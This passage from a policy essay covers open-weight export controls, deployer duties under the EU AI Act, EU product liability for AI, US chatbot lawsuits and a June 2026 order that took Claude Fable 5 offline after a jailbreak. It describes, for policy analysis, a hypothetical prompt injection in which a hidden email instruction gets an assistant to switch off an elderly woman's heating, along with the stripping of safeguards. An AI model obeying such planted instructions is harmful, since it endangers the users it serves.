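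The rule isn't designed to prevent misuse of published models. It sorts customers largely by where they or their parent companies are based, so it wouldn't stop an American criminal from renting the same chips to run a model stripped of its safeguards. A government could also ask data centres to look for suspicious activity, but they would often have to inspect a customer's private work to know which model it was running. Neither measure would cover small models that run on ordinary computers. If small models keep getting more capable, controls on data centres will matter less.

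The developer's own country could also impose controls before the weights leave it. On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Fourteen would be banned from export and the rest would need a licence. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance. Registration covers licensing technology to foreigners, which seems very similar to publishing a model under an open licence, though ChinaTalk says it is unclear what counts as exporting a model.

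If China applied the rules this way, it could stop future Chinese models from being published, which no American control on downloads could do. But it couldn't recover the Qwen models, which people have downloaded more than a billion times.

Critics doubt that controls on published models can work. One essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be easy to evade and that each model's risks should determine how it is released. Another argues that controls may delay a rival country but can't determine who leads in AI when developers everywhere share and adapt models. These objections are strong against controls on model files but weaker against controls on large amounts of computing power, since an attacker who copies a model for free still needs hardware to run it.

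### What a ban on open weights would involve

Some people would go further and ban certain open-weight models. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what such a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it and how it would affect digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it depends on).

The answers depend on whether a government forbids developers to publish a model, forbids libraries and hosts to supply it, or forbids people to use it. A ban on publishing is the easiest to enforce, because the government can identify the developer and there are no copies yet, but it has no effect on developers abroad. A ban on supply can reach foreign models, but only through companies the government can order to comply. To enforce a ban on use, the government would have to find out what people run on their own machines.

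Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes the best argument for trying to restrict distribution. It argues that government tests for dangerous models achieve little if anyone may distribute the models that fail. The essay also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

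Peng is right about a ban that comes after publication, if the aim is to keep the model from every attacker. Such a ban could still reduce some harms. If a model makes fake sexual images, the damage grows with the number of people who use it, so making it harder to find prevents some of the harm. If a model could help one competent group start an epidemic, removing it from popular sites may achieve very little, because that group needs only one copy and will look harder for it. The case for a ban is therefore strongest when a model could help start an epidemic and has not yet been published, so nobody else has a copy.

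Restricting open-weight models can weaken other countries' sovereignty. Governments abroad saw in June 2026 that Washington could cut off a closed American model, and President Macron warned that month that such an off switch would damage economies building on American AI. Lawfare reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen, within days of the cut-off. A country that had moved its hospitals to open-weight models to avoid being cut off would be unlikely to enforce an American ban on them.

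### Chinese models on government devices

A narrower US proposal would apply only to government use. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 1 October 2026, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices. MeriTalk reports that it would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on those models. The bill went to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee.

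The objection that copies spread elsewhere is weaker here, because the government only has to decide what it installs and buys. The ease with which attackers hijacked agents built on DeepSeek's models is also a reason for caution. But the bill excludes models based on where they were developed, so it would rule out a Chinese model even if it were well secured, and it would do nothing about poorly secured American models. Testing each product's resistance to hijacking would address the danger more directly.

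Agencies would also struggle to know which software the ban covers. National Law Review reports that the Qwen family is the basis for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. A product could contain a model that an American company adapted from another company's version of Qwen, under a name that doesn't mention Qwen, and the seller might not know the model's origin. To enforce the ban, agencies would need suppliers to record which models theirs were built from, and some way to check those records.

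## Organisations that deploy AI systems

A government agency that decides which models its staff may use is acting as a deployer, and so is a hospital that gives its nurses a chatbot.

### What a deployer controls

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses and doctors an assistant that answers questions about drug doses by searching the hospital's treatment guidelines. The hospital decides that staff may use it for adults but not for newborns. It also decides who can log in, whether the assistant can open patient records or change a prescription, whether a pharmacist has to check its answers, and which answers to keep on file. An assistant that can only display text can't change a prescription, whatever the model outputs, so limiting its access is probably the hospital's strongest safeguard.

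The hospital normally can't see the training data, change the filters on the supplier's servers or stop the supplier from updating the model. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, warns that suppliers don't always announce these updates and that they retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release.

### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives duties to deployers of high-risk systems. The table shows how the main ones, taken from the European Commission's *Article 26* page, apply to the hospital.

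| Duty | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Don't use an assistant designed for adults to work out a baby's dose |
| Give oversight to people with the training, authority and support to do it | Give a pharmacist time to check answers and the power to overrule them |
| Use relevant and representative input data, where the deployer controls it | Keep the treatment guidelines up to date |
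| Monitor the system | Regularly compare a sample of answers with a pharmacist's |
| Suspend use and report if a risk appears | Turn the assistant off, then tell its supplier and the national regulator |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them | Save the assistant's records, or get access to the supplier's |

The hospital must suspend the assistant as soon as it has reason to think that using the assistant as instructed may put patients at risk. It doesn't have to find the cause first, which is sensible because it often can't. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system at work.

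None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, along with the provider's duties, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices in the 2028 group. The hospital's assistant would probably count as a medical device because it advises on treatment.

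If a system is already on the market by then, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that starts using an assistant in July 2028 could therefore keep using it for years without any duties under Article 26. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change.

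The EU's ban on abusive AI-made sexual images, which already applies, is less strict for deployers than for suppliers. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. A company that uses a poorly safeguarded image tool for lawful work does not break the ban, even if the tool accidentally produces a forbidden image.

*Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) criticises the Act's deployer duties as mainly procedural. They require record-keeping and human oversight, but nobody assesses whether the organisation can do either well. A multinational with its own auditors and a small recruitment firm with an off-the-shelf tool fall into the same risk class.

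A hospital could assign someone to review AI output and still let a serious error through. The Substack essay *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?* describes a healthy man in London who was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025. An AI summary in his medical record contained a fabricated diagnosis of diabetes. According to the NHS, a staff member had noticed problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version. A nurse questioned the entry the next day, at a blood test the man had already booked.

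### What each party can see

The patient knew that he had never had diabetes, but neither the software company nor the model's developer knew this. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, explains how different parties end up with different information about AI after its release. It distinguishes information about which products contain a model, how people use those products, and what harm results. For the hospital's assistant, this information would be divided roughly as follows.

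| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own updates, and requests from many customers if its contracts allow | Whether a nurse followed the answer, and what happened to the patient |
| Company selling the assistant | Ratings, corrections and complaints from all its hospitals | Why the developer's model has started answering differently |
| Hospital | Its own prescriptions, guidelines and patients' outcomes | Similar incidents at other hospitals |
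| Patient | Symptoms and personal history | Often, that anybody used AI |

A deployer may notice a failure that its supplier can't. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) reports that Abridge, which makes software for writing medical notes, monitors clinicians' corrections, star ratings and comments. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist whose employer uses the software, says it misses emotional tone, and that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say. When Boyer rewrites a sentence, Abridge can see the change but not how the patient sounded. If a busy clinician overlooks an error, Abridge receives no correction.

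Developers are better placed than deployers to notice rare faults. If one answer in 50,000 gives a dose in the wrong unit, a hospital whose staff ask 200 questions a day would get such an answer about once every eight months, and would probably treat it as a fluke. A developer serving 1,000 such hospitals would be giving four of these answers a day.

The developer can also find causes that no deployer can see. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three faults that Anthropic reported in its service in 2025. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Customers could see that some answers got worse, but only Anthropic could trace the problem to its routing.

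The developer is unlikely to recognise four wrong doses a day among millions of requests unless hospitals report them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that developers may have more data about downstream use than they can examine. A useful report would give the question, the answer, what was wrong with it and the time, without naming the patient. Stein and Dunlop want governments to require more reporting, and want companies and major deployers to make a senior employee accountable for it. They accept that privacy limits what anyone should share.

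### A closed model that changes overnight

In the first version of the hospital case, a software company builds the assistant on a developer's closed model and sells it to the hospital. One Tuesday night the developer updates the model. After the update, the assistant writes shorter answers, and some leave out the warning to reduce a dose for patients with weak kidneys. The next afternoon a pharmacist notices two prescriptions with doses that are too high.

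The hospital may have had no way of knowing about the update. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine used version names, but the model behind a name can change. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. At most four of the nine documented changes in how an existing version behaved. None let outsiders confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the company's published safety tests, so the hospital couldn't rely on those tests to judge whether Wednesday's model was safe.

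Most AI medical devices stay fixed after approval, and every improvement needs retraining and validation, according to Farhad Abtahi of Sweden's Karolinska Institute, quoted in Newsbeast's Greek news report *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*. Under his team's framework, a new version can be approved, approved with conditions, sent for clinical review or rejected.

A hospital can do something similar with its own tests. Chishti and colleagues recommend a separate minimum score for each kind of risk, because an average can hide a dangerous change. Suppose the hospital has 50 test questions about doses and 250 about ward procedures. The old model gets 49 and 225 right, and the updated one gets 45 and 245 right. The total rises from 274 to 290, but the updated model gets five dose questions wrong instead of one. A hospital that required at least 49 correct answers about doses would reject it.

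The hospital can reject an update only if the supplier lets customers keep the old version. Otherwise it would have to run its tests every night and be ready to turn the assistant off before the morning shift. The method also needs better evidence. Chishti and colleagues tried it on 25 programming prompts, and one piece of code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the model, but ordinary variation between answers could also explain the result.

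The hospital is responsible for whether a pharmacist checks risky prescriptions and for how long staff keep using the assistant after she reports a problem, but not for the change to the model. The software company had a better chance of preventing the error, because it chose the model and could have negotiated for a fixed version or notice of changes. The hospital could have asked about both before buying the assistant.

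### Downloaded weights that only the hospital can maintain

In the second version, the hospital's own staff build the assistant on downloaded weights and run it on the hospital's servers. No supplier can change it overnight, and the hospital has all the records. But if the model leaves out the kidney warning, it will keep doing so until the hospital fixes it or installs a corrected version from the developer.

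A hospital's AI model can become less reliable as patients and equipment change, or if the hospital adopts a new dosing guideline that contradicts what the model learned in training. The hospital therefore has to keep testing the model even when nobody has changed it.

The hospital also takes on more legal duties. Because it builds a high-risk system and puts it into use under its own name, it becomes the provider as well as the deployer, as it would if it had built the assistant on a closed model. Once the rules apply, it will need a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment that the assistant meets the Act's requirements. Using free weights doesn't exempt the hospital from these duties. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, the exemption for open-source systems excludes those put into service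 as high-risk.

If the missing warning harms a patient, the hospital is therefore more responsible than in the first version, because it chose the model and only it could repair its copy. That seems fair for a large teaching hospital with its own engineers. A small hospital with two IT staff probably shouldn't build such an assistant. If it does, its main mistake is taking on work it can't do.

Large hospitals can overreach too. In Mondaq's *Day 3 Notes From The 44th Annual J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference*, Sarah Murray of the American hospital group UCSF Health says that the group turned on one pilot across the whole organisation, planning to turn it off if it caused harm. Two years earlier, it would have gone clinic by clinic. In January 2026, it had 90 tools waiting. Turning a tool off is a good safeguard only if somebody notices the harm. If each of the 90 tools needed half a day of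 expert checking a week, UCSF would need nine full-time people for the checks.

### Losing the model

A hospital that depends on a closed model can also lose access to it entirely. Suppliers regularly retire old versions, and Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, found that they gave between two weeks' and a year's notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days.

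Kim searched public software projects on GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model, and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. Longer notice seems to help. With 60 to 114 days' notice, about 89% of changes away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 13% of changes away from an OpenAI service with a year's notice. The need to rewrite code to leave that service may also have encouraged people to plan. Many of the projects may have had few users, and only 40% of the late changes clearly repaired something that had broken.

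Some programs failed without anybody noticing. One that identified dog breeds began answering "Golden Retriever" every time. A hospital assistant that gave every patient the same dose would be far more dangerous than one that displayed an error message. The hospital should therefore make sure its assistant visibly stops when it can't reach the model.

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 under a US government order, with no notice to customers. The law firm Steptoe concluded from this that businesses shouldn't let anything critical depend on a single model, and should consider continuity when they choose a supplier.

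A second model is an imperfect backup because it will answer differently and the hospital has to test it in advance. For drug doses, printed guidelines and a pharmacist on call may work better. Running a model from downloaded weights would also avoid a sudden shutdown. But suppliers need to be able to withdraw a dangerous model quickly, so any law requiring long notice would need an exception for emergencies.

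### Whether regulators should concentrate on deployers

The argument for concentrating on deployers is that harm depends on how a model is used. The same model can do little damage planning menus for a hospital canteen but could kill someone by recommending the wrong dose. Terren describes a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. The bias came from past hiring decisions, and the employer used the tool without meaningful oversight. A developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and a regulator that knows hospitals can write better rules for them than one that knows only AI. Terren wants this focus on deployers alongside work on making models safe.

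The argument is much weaker when the fault is in a model that many deployers share. If 5,000 hospitals use assistants built on one closed model, they may all lose the kidney warning on the same night, and none of them can retrain the model. Each could buy a filter, but the developer can usually correct the fault once for far less. Kim's results also suggest that many deployers would act late even with a published deadline, and that experience wouldn't change this. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of changes came late both the first time and afterwards.

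Regulators therefore have to give the developer duties too, because a hospital needs its help to meet even the deployer's duties. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring suppliers to disclose any change to components such as filters and standing instructions, and to retest the whole system if its abilities or refusals change by more than a set amount. With that notice, the hospital could have run its dose questions before the Wednesday shift, and a regulator could fairly ask why it hadn't. When the hospital runs downloaded weights, the developer can supply only warnings and corrected versions, so the regulator has to check much more carefully whether the hospital has the staff to use them.

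## Who pays for harm when a safeguard fails

A regulator can fine a hospital that kept using a faulty AI assistant, but the fine does not compensate the patient who received the wrong dose. To get compensation, she has to show that somebody is liable.

### Carelessness and defects

Under negligence law, an injured person must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under product liability, she must show that a defect in a product caused the harm, but she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If a glass bottle explodes in her hand, the manufacturer can be liable even if its factory followed every sensible procedure.

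The difference between negligence and product liability matters for AI because outsiders rarely know what happened inside a developer. In a negligence case, the claimant might need internal emails to show that staff ignored a report that the safeguard could be bypassed. In a product liability case, she can focus on what the model did, but she may have to persuade the court that an AI model is a product.

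### The new European rules

In the European Union, a new law removes most of that doubt. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date one day earlier in May.

The table lists the rules that matter most for AI. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, guide courts but don't bind them.

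| Subject | Rule | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Software is a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet | Article 4(1), recital 13 |
| Defect | A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires | Article 7(1) |
| Later defects | A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after release, but not if it came from software still under the manufacturer's control | Article 11(1)(c) and 11(2)(b) |
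| Missing updates | A manufacturer also can't use that defence if the defect is the lack of a safety update that was within its control | Article 11(2)(c) |
| Control | A manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates, or if it authorises somebody else's changes | Article 4(5), recital 19 |
| Modifiers | Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer | Articles 4(7), 4(18) and 8(2) |
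| Free software | The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity | Article 2(2) |

The directive makes the manufacturer pay if a missing update leaves the product defective and somebody gets hurt, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish updates. Under recital 32, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. This closes much of the responsibility gap over payment.

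Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. If an attack on a water plant made residents ill, they might have a claim against a manufacturer, but the water company couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its wrecked pumps.

Each country also has to write the directive into its own law, and until it does, an injured person generally can't rely on the new rules against a private company. The deadline was 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn.

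The national laws will differ. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but Finland plans to keep excluding this defence. A developer there couldn't avoid paying by showing that a bypass was undiscoverable.

Products released before 9 December stay under the old rules, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. A model that went on sale in the summer of 2026 probably comes under the new rules only if its developer later changes it substantially.

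### One injury and three models

Suppose an 81-year-old woman uses an AI assistant that reads her email and controls her heating. One January night, a stranger sends her an email with hidden instructions to turn the heating off. The assistant has a safeguard against following such instructions, but the safeguard fails to catch this wording. A neighbour finds her the next morning with severe hypothermia. Nobody can trace the sender. Her country has adopted the directive, and the software is new enough for it to apply.

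If the developer of a closed model sold her the assistant, she has a strong claim. A researcher had reported the wording six weeks earlier, and the developer hadn't fixed the problem. That report would be her best evidence in a negligence case. Under the directive, she doesn't need to prove carelessness. The test is whether the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one that lets strangers turn off the heating probably is. The developer might reply that the assistant was safe when she signed up, because nobody had come up with this wording yet. That defence fails if the developer could have supplied a safety update and didn't. The developer can't reduce its liability by blaming the sender (Article 13) or by relying on terms of service that limit what it pays (Article 15).

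If nobody had reported the wording, negligence would be much harder to prove. Under the directive, the developer would still be liable unless it showed that the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced knowledge available. Its own staff's knowledge would not matter, so a developer gains nothing by staying ignorant of flaws in its safeguards. Since people usually find bypasses by trying enough prompts, few developers are likely to prove that a defect was undiscoverable.

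Now suppose her grandson installed a free, altered copy of an open-weight model on her computer. An anonymous hobbyist had fine-tuned it to be chattier and, without noticing, weakened the safeguard. The hobbyist doesn't count as a manufacturer because he wasn't acting commercially. The original developer can argue that the defect arose after the model left its control, so she may well get nothing from either of them.

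Her lawyer could still argue that the developer was in control, because control under the directive includes changes that a manufacturer authorises, and an open licence such as MIT authorises everyone to modify the model. If a court accepted this, the developer would be liable for changes it had never seen. A court might reject the argument, since under recital 18 a manufacturer doesn't consent to somebody connecting another component merely by making it possible or not forbidding it. But an open licence expressly permits modification.

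If a company had built the assistant on the same open-weight model and sold it to her, she would again have a strong claim. The company is the manufacturer of the whole product, so it can't avoid liability by proving that the fault was in a model it downloaded. If the model's developer wasn't acting commercially, the company alone is liable. If the developer was acting commercially and its model was defective, she can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can seek a share from the other. The developer isn't liable if it proves that the fault was in the assistant's design, for instance because the company let emails change the heating without asking her. If the company had sent her a fix and she had carelessly ignored it, a court could reduce her compensation.

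Liability therefore depends heavily on what counts as commercial. A developer can be covered without charging for its model, because the directive includes products that businesses supply free of charge. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service may well be acting commercially, while a charity usually isn't. The directive doesn't mention weights, so a developer might also argue that a file of numbers alone is information rather than software, and so isn't a product.

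Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen in its initial risk assessment, and also affects the danger. Unlike the Commission's one-third compute rule, this test could cover a change that takes very little compute. But a careful developer will foresee that people will strip its model's safeguards, so, oddly, stripping them may not count as substantial. This loophole is small, because a company that sells the stripped model under its own name is its manufacturer anyway.

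### Chatbots in American courts

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. The leading cases concern suicides.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been using Character.AI, the company's app for talking to AI characters. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

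In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the product liability claims go ahead but dismissed the emotional distress claim, Futurism reported. She found that the chatbot was a product under Florida law, according to the legal news report Mealey's *Judge* (2025). The defendants had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Mealey's reported that the output was not protected speech, which is more definite than the judge's own words.

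*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that developers make expressive choices when they train a model and that the model's output conveys those choices. This argument is more convincing for a style or opinion that a developer chose than for an answer that safeguards should have blocked, because the developer was trying to prevent that answer.

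The case ended before a trial could test any of this. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it and four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). So the ruling is one trial judge's view at an early stage, and other courts don't have to follow it.

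The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, accusing it of distributing a defective product and failing to warn them about known dangers. *Raine v. OpenAI* is still in progress. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It argues that he misused the product and broke terms that forbid asking for advice about self-harm, and that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT. Under the European directive, those terms couldn't limit OpenAI's liability to an injured person. A court applying the directive would also have to consider how children foreseeably behave.

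A California court has combined *Raine* with 11 similar cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the claims in eight of them. Four rely partly on the idea that breaking a criminal law, such as the ban on encouraging suicide, is itself negligence. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is protected speech.

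In October, more cases followed when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, mainly alleging that it had claimed its products were safe when they weren't (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A claim about misleading the public may succeed even if courts decide that a chatbot isn't a product.

The American suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University most resemble the water-plant example, because the victims weren't the ones using ChatGPT. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company isn't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November it asked the court to dismiss amended versions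 of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

A social media ruling may show how courts could avoid the speech problem. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a young user, though Meta expects to win on appeal. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) explains that the judge separated harm caused by a platform's design from harm caused by its content. This distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot, because its design produces the content. But it fits safeguards fairly well, because a claimant can complain about a missing age check or a broken filter without asking the court to hold the company liable for particular words.

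### Whether liability makes the right party act

The economic argument for liability is that a developer that has to pay for the harm its model causes will fix a bypass whenever the fix costs less than the damages it would otherwise expect to pay. No regulator has to know what the fix costs or order it. This works best when the party that pays is also the one that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, as a closed model's developer often is.

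Liability works less well when victims can't collect compensation. In these invented cases, the expected harm is the loss multiplied by its chance of occurring within a year, and the repair would remove the danger completely.

| Case | Chance of harm | Size of loss | Expected harm | Developer expects to pay | Cost of repair | Cheaper for the developer to repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All victims can prove their claims | 10% | $50 million | $5 million | $5 million | $1 million | Yes |
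| Victims can prove only a tenth of the loss | 10% | $50 million | $5 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | No |
| The loss far exceeds the developer's $2 billion in assets | 0.1% | $50 billion | $50 million | $2 million | $10 million | No |

The repair is worth making in all three cases, but only in the first does liability give the developer enough reason to make it.

Proving what caused an injury is hard because several things usually contribute to it. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after talking to ChatGPT. Both estates sued OpenAI, and in April 2026 a federal judge let the two cases continue side by side. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge as saying that whether the model caused the mother's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. Each estate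 may therefore have to prove its own chain of causes, partly from conversations that OpenAI holds.

The directive makes such claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The manufacturer can still try to disprove the claim. These rules help most when the developer keeps its model closed and has logs. When someone runs a private copy, any record of what happened may exist only on the owner's machine, and there may be no record at all.

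An anonymous modifier has little reason to fear liability, because victims can't find him. But under the directive, if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, a commercial distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim asking. A hosting company that sells access to altered models may therefore have a reason to find out who uploaded them, though a model library that offers a hobbyist's work for free probably doesn't.

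The directive forbids caps on liability for catastrophic losses, but no law can make a company pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance would make more money available, and insurers might require better safeguards before covering a model, but insurers can run out of money too. Liability is therefore a poor way to prevent an epidemic, and governments shouldn't treat it as a substitute for testing a model before release.

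### Whether it pays to give up control

Suppose two developers release equally capable models, but only one publishes its weights. Attackers later invent a bypass that works on both models, and it injures users. The closed developer is likely to pay if it fails to supply an update. The open-weight developer can argue that it no longer controlled the copies. If that argument succeeds, the law favors the developer that can no longer fix the problem.

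The reward is smaller than it looks. A bypass that works on an unaltered copy was probably possible on the day of release, so the developer would struggle to argue that the defect arose later. A commercial developer that can still publish corrected versions may also still have control under the directive's definition. It would then be liable for failing to offer a fix, but not for an owner's failure to install one. That seems fair, because the developer would be responsible only for what it can still do.

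Publishing a model makes it harder to charge for, so few companies would publish one only to avoid lawsuits. The incentive to avoid liability is more likely to affect what a developer does after publishing. If a developer stays liable because it can supply updates, it might disband the team that makes them, leaving it less able to help honest users.

The incentive problem remains most serious for altered copies. Buytaert points out that a developer controls the release decision, so one solution is for courts to judge a model by the changes that people were likely to make to it. The directive partly allows this, since courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. Developers know that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so the 81-year-old woman could argue that the original model was defective because its safeguards were too fragile to survive ordinary use. The argument would be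 weaker if an attacker had stripped the safeguards to commit a crime, because recital 46 describes foreseeable use in terms of lawful behaviour.

It would be reasonable to hold a developer liable for harm from an altered copy of its model if the model's marginal risk was high, or if the developer hadn't tested what others could turn it into. Making developers pay for the harm from every alteration they could foresee would go too far. Safeguards are so easy to remove that hardly anyone could then afford to publish even a fairly harmless model.

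That would be closer to negligence than to product liability, since a developer that tested properly and published a low-risk model wouldn't have to pay. The woman whose grandson downloaded the altered copy might still receive nothing. Article 8(5) lets countries compensate people like her through a fund, preferably without using public money. If all commercial developers had to contribute, including those that publish their weights, a developer couldn't avoid paying by giving up control of its model.

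## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Compensation comes only after somebody has been hurt, so a government that thinks a released model is dangerous may want to act sooner. The US government did so on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time Washington had explicitly limited the release of a leading model.

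### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for approved security partners. The company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and officials hadn't objected, according to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

According to Herrera and Nolan, officials were already uneasy about who could use an earlier Mythos model. The government had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls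 before Fable 5 came out.

Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

| Date and US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Jassy speaks to Bessent; at least five other companies also call officials that evening or the next morning |
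| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5, by their account |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by Anthropic's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington have ended without agreement |
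| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign staff. He warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

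### The government's account

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's side the next day. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or pull the model, and Amodei had refused. The government then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon had to be serious.

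The government had stronger reasons for concern than some of its critics acknowledged. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, so Fable 5 was safe to sell only if its safeguards worked. The company that gave the warning had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had good reason not to raise a false alarm. In April, outsiders had also used information from a data breach to gain access to a restricted Mythos model. CyberScoop reports that officials thought that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

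Sacks seems to be right that Anthropic wouldn't pull the model voluntarily. The company hasn't publicly claimed that it offered to, and it told officials that the bypass was too minor to matter. It is much less clear that Anthropic refused to fix the bypass. The filter that blocked it came more than two weeks later, and nobody could have built and tested one in 90 minutes, so in practice the government was asking for a suspension.

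### What the bypass did

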